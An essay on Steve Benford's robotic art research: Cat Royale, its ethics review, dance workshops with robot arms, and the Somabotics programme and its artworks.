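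No cat had to leave the room because of stress or injury, and nobody used the emergency button. The cats usually came down from their perches to play, often for several minutes, and waited at the door to be let in. The welfare officer, the owner and the rest of the team thought the cats mostly enjoyed it, though Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate the play. Daniel Mills, an animal behaviour specialist at Lincoln who advised the project, said the cats seemed to have grown closer to one another. But they had also spent more than two weeks in new surroundings with a lot of human attention, and there was no comparable group of cats without a robot.

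### Designing the room as well as the robot

The main lesson Schneiders and colleagues drew was that much of what made the games work lay outside the robot. They argued that designers should plan a whole "robot world", including the surroundings and the people who keep the robot running. To describe this world, they borrowed three of the layers into which the writer Stewart Brand divides a building: its movable stuff, its space plan and its services.

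The stuff was mainly toys. A string moves in ways that would be hard to program, and a soft toy takes the biting and clawing that might otherwise go to the robot arm. The space plan put food, beds and litter trays beyond the robot's reach and gave the cats high places where they could watch before joining in. Services included power, cables, and hatches people could reach through without letting a cat out. Schneiders and colleagues cite robot lawnmowers that have badly injured hedgehogs as an example of what happens when designers forget the animals already living in a place.

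They also argued that not every human job should be treated as a gap for better software to fill. They suggested that an owner might enjoy helping a robot play with a cat, with the robot supplying patience and precision and the owner judging the cat's mood. Someone would still have to untangle the string, because cats make messes that the robot cannot clear up.

The lesson is sensible, but the team was bound to reach it by working in such an expensive room. Drury and colleagues give a budget of £250,000, and the team started with an empty space and a large crew. Schneiders and colleagues accept that the set-up is unlikely to transfer directly to homes, which are already full of other things. Their evidence shows that this robot needed its surroundings, but not how much of them a cheaper robot would need.

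### Three ethics boards

Cat Royale had to satisfy three review boards at the university. Benford, Schneiders and colleagues (2024) say in *Charting Ethical Tensions in Multispecies Technology Research through Beneficiary-Epistemology Space* that this took eighteen months, though other accounts give nine or fifteen.

The Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body, which oversees animal research across the university, turned down the first formal application because "there was no clear experimental design". One adviser had also said that the stated goal was cat welfare, while the background seemed to be about the public's mixed feelings towards automation. The team replied that it was developing a technology and making an artwork, not trying to test hypotheses about cat psychology. The board let the project continue, but remained uneasy about the divide between art and science and about the university's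 reputation.

The computer science committee reviewed the research on people and asked for more detail on interviews, surveys and how identities would be protected. It also warned that protests about the cats might grow into a wider complaint about "AI being forced onto animals without their consent (and humans are next)". It approved only the research on people. The science faculty then sent the team to a third board, in the veterinary school, which reviewed the plans for the cats' care and asked the team to tell the public that this was a one-off exercise whose results did not apply to other cats.

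The hardest practical question was whether to let the cats leave the room. Researchers in animal-computer interaction distinguish mediated consent, which an owner gives on an animal's behalf, from contingent consent, which the animal gives by joining in or walking away. The cats could walk away from the robot but couldn't leave the room, so at most they consented to the games and not to being in the room. The team decided against a cat door, partly because the space outside was dark and full of cables, with a door that might be open to the street, and partly to keep the artwork running. The welfare officer or the owner could have a distressed cat taken out, but a cat that was only bored might have to wait for the end of a three-hour session.

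The project also raised the question of whether people may use cats to make other people think. The team answered that the cats benefited too, since they had a comfortable room and plenty of play, and that pets already meet robots that nobody designed with them in mind. But the work relied on viewers feeling some unease about the cats, even though the team had done its best to remove any reason for it. Benford and colleagues admit that they never gave the boards this artistic reason for choosing cats. They thought it was outside the boards' scope, or perhaps feared that it would confuse matters further. The omission was significant because the boards were trying to establish who the project was for.

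Benford and colleagues later drew a chart to explain the disagreements. One axis separates research that benefits people from research that benefits animals. The other concerns what counts as knowledge, and runs from objective findings tested by experiment to interpretations that depend partly on the researcher's viewpoint. Veterinary science mostly seeks experimental knowledge to benefit animals, and medical science seeks it to benefit people. The computer science committee was used to interpretive work, but only work meant to benefit people. Cat Royale was interpretive, and its team claimed benefits for both people and animals, a combination that none of the boards normally handled.

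The chart helps explain why the boards found the risks easier to discuss than the benefits. Everyone recognises an injured cat as a harm, but a veterinary scientist may not count an artist's design insight as a benefit. The chart does not show how much insight would justify keeping a bored cat indoors. Benford and colleagues recommended setting up boards with expertise in both people and animals, and warned their own field against becoming "research tourists" who borrow another discipline's methods and leave it to deal with the damage. The team wrote this account itself, although board members saw drafts.

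### What three cats and a film can show

Benford did not expect general findings about cats. "This is an artwork not a science lab," he wrote before the filming. The three cats came from one family, and the artists who scored their play also wanted a lively show. Nobody tested whether the cats would have liked the toys just as much if a person or a simple motor had moved them.

The twelve days are better evidence about the safety of the whole arrangement than about the robot, because a slow, weak arm that stopped whenever its operator let go of a button had little chance of hurting anyone. Schneiders, Chamberlain and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *TAS for Cats* that the project required several kinds of trust. People had to trust the system with the cats, the artists had to trust it to produce something worth watching, and everyone had to trust the cats not to damage the robot, which Clover's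 behaviour gave them reason to doubt.

The film is an odd way to find out whether the public would trust such a robot. Captions announced the next game and each change in happiness, but the crew never appeared, so the robot looked more independent than it was. Blast Theory's website explained the human approval and the dead man's switch, though not every gallery visitor would have read it. Matt Adams hoped viewers would learn something about their own response from the feeling in their stomachs as they watched. That is a reasonable aim for an artwork, but viewers' reactions only become evidence once somebody asks about them. Kate Devlin of King's College London planned to survey visitors to the Science Gallery in London about automated care. In *Cat Royale*, Adams, Tandavanitj and colleagues (2025) still described a systematic analysis of the audience's response as ongoing.

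The World Science Festival in Brisbane showed the Cat Royale footage on a delay during the twelve days, and the artists then cut 576 hours of it to a film of seven or eight hours. The film went to the Science Gallery from June 2023 to January 2024, and to Cardiff, Taipei and Warsaw in 2024. With the highlights online, Adams and colleagues estimate that hundreds of thousands of people have seen some of it. Cat Royale won a public-vote Webby Award in 2024, and at that year's CHI conference the robot-worlds paper won a best paper award and the ethics paper received an honourable mention.

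### Improvising with robots

In *How Artists Improvise and Provoke Robotics* (2024), Benford, Garrett and colleagues compared Cat Royale with two other works. One was the Broncomatic (2010 to 2012), made with the artist Brendan Walker, a mechanical rodeo bull that turned according to its rider's breathing. Riders scored more points by breathing more, which also made it harder to stay on. To automate the ride, the team built a Lego mechanism that pushed the bull's ordinary controls as a human operator would, so the manufacturer's safety limits stayed in force.

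Different Bodies, a TAS project that began in 2023, brought disabled dancers together with robots. Candoco Dance Company and researchers from Coventry, Nottingham and KTH in Stockholm took part. Over five workshops they tried several machines, including Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, and settled on a pair of Franka arms. Software made the second arm copy the first, so one dancer could push and pull the first arm with their hands and body while another improvised around the second.

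The dancers turned out to be highly skilled at managing risk, though some of those involved had expected them to be especially vulnerable. The robots, which had seemed powerful and dangerous, froze when the dancers pushed them to their physical limits. The dancers preferred to work with the arms' limitations rather than have a hidden person fake abilities the arms lacked. The team still kept observers beside the robots, ready to shut them down.

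Benford and colleagues concluded from these works that artists help robotics by improvising and by provoking. Artists improvise because a public show has to work, which reveals jobs nobody had planned for. They can also provoke questions about ethics, basic concepts, methods or what counts as knowledge. The researchers chose the examples from their own projects and identified the common themes afterwards, so the paper is more useful for suggesting how artists can help than for showing how often they do.

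As an example of a conceptual provocation, Benford said on the podcast that he was tired of hearing that AI should be explainable, since people enjoy art partly because it does not explain itself. Tim Smith-Laing, of the Royal Academy of Arts, objected that he would want to know how a driverless car decided to run him over. Benford replied that people are black boxes too, since they can give an account of why they did something but not of which neurons fired. Smith-Laing agreed, but the reply does not quite answer his objection, because a crash investigator needs some way to find the fault whether or not the driver is human.

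### CRADLE

CRADLE, a six-month project on responsible creative AI funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council, also dealt with the people behind the scenes. The philosopher Lydia Farina led it, and Benford was a co-investigator. It aimed to design a "dynamic archive" that would keep growing and record how people made a work with AI as well as the result.

At a workshop in Nottingham on 25 March 2024, Benford presented a map of Cat Royale as an "ecology of trust", a set of rings with the cats' room in the middle, then the control room, the studio, the public, and finally the ethics boards and funders. The group discussed following trustworthiness through these rings as a trajectory, an idea Benford had developed for journeys through mixed reality, but thought a single path might be too linear. Some wanted the archive to keep rejected decisions so that users could ask how the work might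 have turned out differently.

Drury and colleagues also record a suggestion that the archive could encourage a positive response to autonomous systems, to counter hostile media coverage. This is hard to reconcile with the hub's own distinction between being trusted and deserving trust, because an archive designed to win trust is a poor place to check whether a system deserves it. Another group wondered whether AI could speak for Ghostbuster, Clover and Pumpkin, offering a point of view that even the researchers lacked.

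## The Turing AI Fellowship and Somabotics, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Benford won a £6 million Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowship to spend five years making robotic artworks and studying how people respond to them. It was one of three fellowships in a £15 million round that UKRI funded and EPSRC delivered, according to the University of Nottingham's *World-leading researcher named as Turing fellow* (2024). The British government set up these fellowships to keep leading AI researchers in the country and attract others from abroad. Ten people had received one by February 2025, according to the government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* page. The government expects each fellow to establish a research centre, develop their team's careers and engage with ethical questions throughout.

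The other two new fellows had more obviously practical aims. Subramanian Ramamoorthy at Edinburgh was to work on assistive robots that individual users could teach, and Stefanos Zafeiriou at Imperial College London on smart assistants that could handle any kind of data. According to UKRI's *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows*, Benford promised robots that would embrace, groom, dance and play music with people. He also planned to explore how AI could deal with ambiguity and treat failure as a source of improvisation. His programme, Somabotics, would tour the artworks internationally, run a summer school and release a toolkit for designers.

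### Soma design

Soma is Greek for body, and soma design is a method that starts from how a technology feels to the body. LI-MA, a media art organisation in Amsterdam and a partner in the programme, explains in *Somabotics* that designers try things out on themselves, attending to movement, breath and touch. Designers also work with people such as dancers, who have a trained physical sense of weight and balance that is hard to put into words. Kristina Höök of KTH in Stockholm wrote a book on designing with the body in 2018, and Benford had been publishing with her on soma design since 2020.

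Somabotics' *About us* lists three research questions. The first is how to extend the "mindsbodies" of robots and humans so that they engage with more of the variety of human bodily experience. The second is how this could help people improve their aesthetic bodily practices, and what social concerns it would raise. The third is how it could help AI researchers study embodiment more creatively. These questions are so broad that almost any of the artworks would count as progress on them.

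### The case for giving AI a body

Somabotics' *Creatively Embodying AI* bases the programme on the view that AI's purpose is to help people make meaning of the world, themselves and their relationship to AI. It argues that meaning arises from experiences that encourage interpretation and reflection, which art can provide. It also argues that people make meaning through the body as well as the mind, because they understand the world by living in it physically. Its argument for robots is that AI can therefore support meaning-making only if it has a form that engages our bodies.

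That doesn't quite follow. The premises show that the person needs a body, which they already have. A novel can change how someone sees their life, and a conversation with a text-only chatbot might do the same. To exclude such cases, the argument needs the further premise that systems without bodies miss some kind of meaning that matters.

Benford co-wrote, with 37 others, a paper that strengthens the objection because it describes interpretation that needs no robot. *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) argues that generative AI already "does" interpretation, though not as humans do. (Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation.) A language model uses the context to work out what could plausibly come next, and several continuations may be legitimate. It adjusts its reading of each word to fit the whole passage, and its reading of the passage to fit the words,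 much as a reader moves between a line and the whole poem. Kommers and colleagues add that some interpretation happens between the person and the system.

Kommers and colleagues offer a partial reply in the same paper. They deny that a disembodied model can offer a view from nowhere, since every interpretation comes from some position. But they mean a historical and cultural position, which a model could have without a body. Benford came closer to an answer in 2023 on Riley's podcast, when he said it was really important that an oil painting has oil on it. On that view, the physical material is part of what people respond to, so a robot could provoke kinds of meaning that text cannot. This claim is more modest and easier to defend. Somabotics' *Mission* is nearer to it, since it calls help with making meaning "a vital role" for AI rather than its purpose.

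### Errors as material

Benford's interest in failure and ambiguity had already appeared in a study of AI art, on which he was fourth of five authors. *Machine Learning Processes as Sources of Ambiguity* (Sivertsen, Salimbeni and colleagues, 2024) examined nine artworks that used AI to recognise or generate images. In *Learning to See*, Memo Akten used models' limitations to make something attractive. He fed live video of phone chargers and cloth to models trained on pictures of waves, flowers and fire, and the models turned these objects into seas and flames. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen used a model's limitations to show what was wrong with the data. Their *ImageNet Roulette* let people upload photographs of themselves and gave them labels from a widely used training dataset, some of which were racist.

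Gaver, Beaver and Benford described three kinds of ambiguity in 2003. Sivertsen and colleagues added ambiguity of process, which comes from how an artist selects data, trains a model or applies it. They proposed that AI might be "improvisational rather than dependable, and interpretable rather than explainable", but accepted that dependability matters in safety-critical systems and credit checks.

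Their more surprising argument is that people already rely too much on AI and a tidy explanation might make them trust it even more, whereas an enigmatic system might make them think for themselves. Sivertsen and colleagues raised this as a question, and their evidence cannot settle it. They chose works that were good examples of ambiguity, and they studied the works and the artists' accounts of them, not whether viewers became more critical.

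### Dancers and the limits of a robot arm

Robots that hug or dance have to touch people, which conventional robot safety mostly tries to prevent. In *Somatic Safety*, Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025) re-examined the Different Bodies workshops, where disabled dancers had improvised with a linked pair of Franka robot arms. The team picked out 60 examples from the video, chose 13 for closer study and described three in detail.

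In December 2023 the dancer guiding the first arm swung it faster and faster until it locked. The arm freezes when its speed, acceleration, joint positions or torque (turning force) exceeds the manufacturer's limits. The dancers tried wiggling it back and forth to find the limit, as they might with a human partner, but they could not reliably feel when it was close, so they had to settle for slower movements.

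Two months later a dancer turned their back on the second robot arm while their partner, eyes closed, steered the first. The arm briefly hit the dancer's back. The colleague holding the emergency button was visibly uncomfortable but did not press it, judging that the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. The dancer called it one of their nicest moments with the robot, which had seemed to lead as clearly as a person.

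The third example, from the same day, was more worrying. Someone mistakenly replayed a movement recorded on one arm on the other, which stood in different surroundings. A dancer was leaning back on cushions, with their prostheses off, watching what they took to be a test. For about ten seconds people glanced at one another, shifted position and made concerned noises, but nobody spoke. Then the arm swung close to the dancer's thigh and the operator cut the power. The cushions, which the team had added for safety, may have made it harder for the dancer to move away.

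These sessions led Benford and colleagues to the idea of somatic safety, in which people learn and practise safety through the body as well as reasoning about it beforehand. They suggested that a robot should resist gradually as it nears its limits, so that a person can feel where those limits are. It might also have handles or finger holds, and might learn to recognise unease in the way people move. They also suggested that people should practise with the robot and even find out, within safe limits, what it is like to be hit by it. The operator should practise using the emergency stop too, since she had not been sure she had pressed the button properly.

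The frozen arm is a good argument for softer limits, though the team did not build and test an arm that had them. The near miss is weaker support for somatic safety, because the dancer's skill could do little for someone who was sitting back with no reason to be ready, and an ordinary emergency button stopped the arm. Benford and colleagues want to supplement conventional safety measures, and this example is a strong argument for keeping those measures.

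### Embrace Angels

Embrace Angels lets members of the public, few of whom are trained dancers, have close contact with robots. The artists Karen Lancel and Hermen Maat had the idea during a residency at Nottingham's Cobot Maker Space in July 2023, and built on research into hugging robots by Alexis Block, now at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. They argue in Somabotics' *Embrace Angels* that robots designed never to hurt anyone cannot move unpredictably and so remain "stiff dolls". A human embrace carries some risk of discomfort, and the artists wonder whether people who grow used to risk-free hugs will still dare to embrace one another.

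The Performing Robots Catalogue's *Embrace Angels* describes two white robot arms on pedestals on either side of a red carpet. Two visitors walk slowly along the carpet and join the arms in a group embrace. Spectators contribute stories and memories as prompts for an AI model, which sorts them into categories and generates a gesture. After the visitors let go, the arms replay the movement around the space where the pair had stood.

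At the UK AI Conference in London in June 2025, Kieran Woodward, Benford and six colleagues presented a method that uses a time-series transformer to generate robot embraces. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, learn how each item in a sequence relates to the others. The items are pieces of text in a language model and successive measurements in a time series. For a robot arm, those measurements might be the angles of its joints, so the network can learn to continue a movement as a language model continues a sentence.

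Artists can usually provide only a few demonstrations, so the programme's researchers want models that can create new movements in the same style from those few. Somabotics' *Soma Labels* also describes a paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, on robots that learn the style of a movement from videos of people. The team does not want to give each recorded movement a single correct label, because people read the same gesture differently. The team's summary describes the transformer's embraces as expressive, but does not compare them with ones an artist programmed by hand.

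The public accounts explain much less about what happens during contact. In its festival listing, *Embrace Angels* (2025), Cinekid promised visitors that sensors and AI would help them and the robot "make memories for the future", but did not specify what the sensors measured. Somabotics calls the arms in the latest version semi-automated, which suggests that people keep some control, but its description gives no force limits or procedure for stopping the arms. The Franka arms in the dance workshops had freezing and emergency buttons, but this does not establish what protected visitors here.

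Consent comes up mostly as a theme. LI-MA's *Somabotics* (2025) reports that the artists asked whether a robot can give consent. The visitor's consent seems more urgent. Stepping onto the carpet is a visible choice, but visitors cannot know exactly what embrace the model will generate. This matters particularly at Cinekid, a children's film festival in Amsterdam, which offered the work to visitors aged eight and over.

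The work was first shown at the Nottingham Contemporary gallery on 22 and 23 July 2025, in a closely managed space. At Cinekid, from 11 to 26 October, it was one of many exhibits in an open room, so the team had to reconsider safety and which embraces were suitable. Somabotics' *Embrace Angels at Cinekid Festival* (2025) reported 190 embraces over 12 days, or about 16 a day, with 15 researchers and eight cameras. The festival had told visitors that the robot would gradually improve with practice, but the count does not show that it did. The team's one early observation was that it had been teaching itself, as well as the arms, to embrace. It still had to analyse recordings of the arms and reflections from the artists, though the children's own accounts would be at least as useful.

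For the third showing, at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam from 29 to 31 October 2026, the team planned a nine-metre catwalk with two Franka arms and a chatbot called My Chatbot's Body, which would turn visitors' conversations about touch into poetry on a screen. This plan fits the modest version of Benford's claim better than the strong one, since some of the meaning would come from words.

### Facial Rover, AI LENS and SomaSkin

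Blast Theory's contribution to the programme is Facial Rover, an installation about being touched and watched by AI. Visitors lie back on a lounger and use a warm, fleshy controller to steer a camera over their face. A large screen shows their skin down to the pores, and a soft inflatable robot breathes around their neck. A friendly voice talks them through it while the system collects data about them, as Matt Adams explains in Somabotics' *Facial Rover*. Consent is again part of the subject, because the voice puts people at ease in a way that serves the system. By December 2026 the team had taken a first public prototype to a festival in Dubai, according to Somabotics' *News*.

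The artist and researcher Richard Ramchurn leads AI LENS, which is about AI and filmmaking. It was holding workshops by late 2025, and its event at Broadway Cinema on 29 September 2026 drew more than 80 people, according to Somabotics' *Blog*. The event's title, *Stories from the Latent Space*, refers to the abstract space in which a generative model arranges the patterns it has learned. The SomaSkin toolkit seems to be at an earlier stage. The team has demonstrated it at a two-day workshop whose agenda also included the toolkit's future directions.

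### His views on AI's risks and creative work

The risks Benford discusses in public are mostly to people's work, bodies and judgement. On Riley's podcast he said he expected AI to displace jobs in the arts, particularly at the "factory ends of the industry". He contributed to *Doing AI Differently*, a 2025 Alan Turing Institute white paper led by Hemment and Kommers. It warns that a few dominant AI designs could spread the same limitations across many uses, and that AI could weaken people's control over their own thinking and work. Benford may not agree with everything in the paper, but the first warning fits his interest in systems that allow more than one interpretation.

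In 2023 Benford was unimpressed by generative AI that made "stuff that looks like stuff". He was waiting for a "glitch moment", like when someone first scratched a vinyl record, before people accepted the noise as music, and he was not sure anyone had found AI's equivalent. Yet artists were already exploiting the flaws of image models, as the study he co-wrote the following year described. He may have meant something that would spread as widely as scratching did.

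On the same podcast he argued that art sometimes values surrender above control and playfulness above safety, and that engineers could learn from this. Tim Smith-Laing replied that he felt safer around art than anywhere else, whereas autonomous systems could directly harm people. That distinction is harder to maintain in Somabotics, because its artworks put robot arms around people.

In *Somatic Safety*, Benford and his colleagues treat ethics as a process that continues throughout a project. They had formal approval from Coventry University before the workshops began, but kept returning to ethical questions as the dancers grew bolder. They were also wary of overprotecting disabled people who managed physical risk for a living. That experience is a good reason to trust a professional dancer's judgement, but it gives less guidance about an eight-year-old at a festival.

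He has also continued to write about trust. *Charting the Ecosystem of Trust in Cat Royale* (Benford, Barnard and colleagues, 2025), a case study for a social robotics conference in Naples, describes how the team tried to make the cats' robot trustworthy in practice.

### Team and posts

Benford directs Somabotics, which lists nine other academics, eight researchers, five doctoral students and four operations staff. They include specialists in soft robotics, textiles, performance and Irish traditional music, and some members work at other universities. He remains a professor in the Mixed Reality Laboratory. When he appeared on the podcast Robot Talk in May 2024, he was also directing the Horizon doctoral training centre and the Cobot Maker Space.

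The programme's researchers also organise events for the wider field. In January 2026 they held a workshop on AI for live performance at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Singapore. A second workshop is due in February 2027. The Fourth UK AI Conference took place at the Hilton in Nottingham on 29 and 30 September 2026. Somabotics lists it among its events but does not name Benford as an organiser or speaker.
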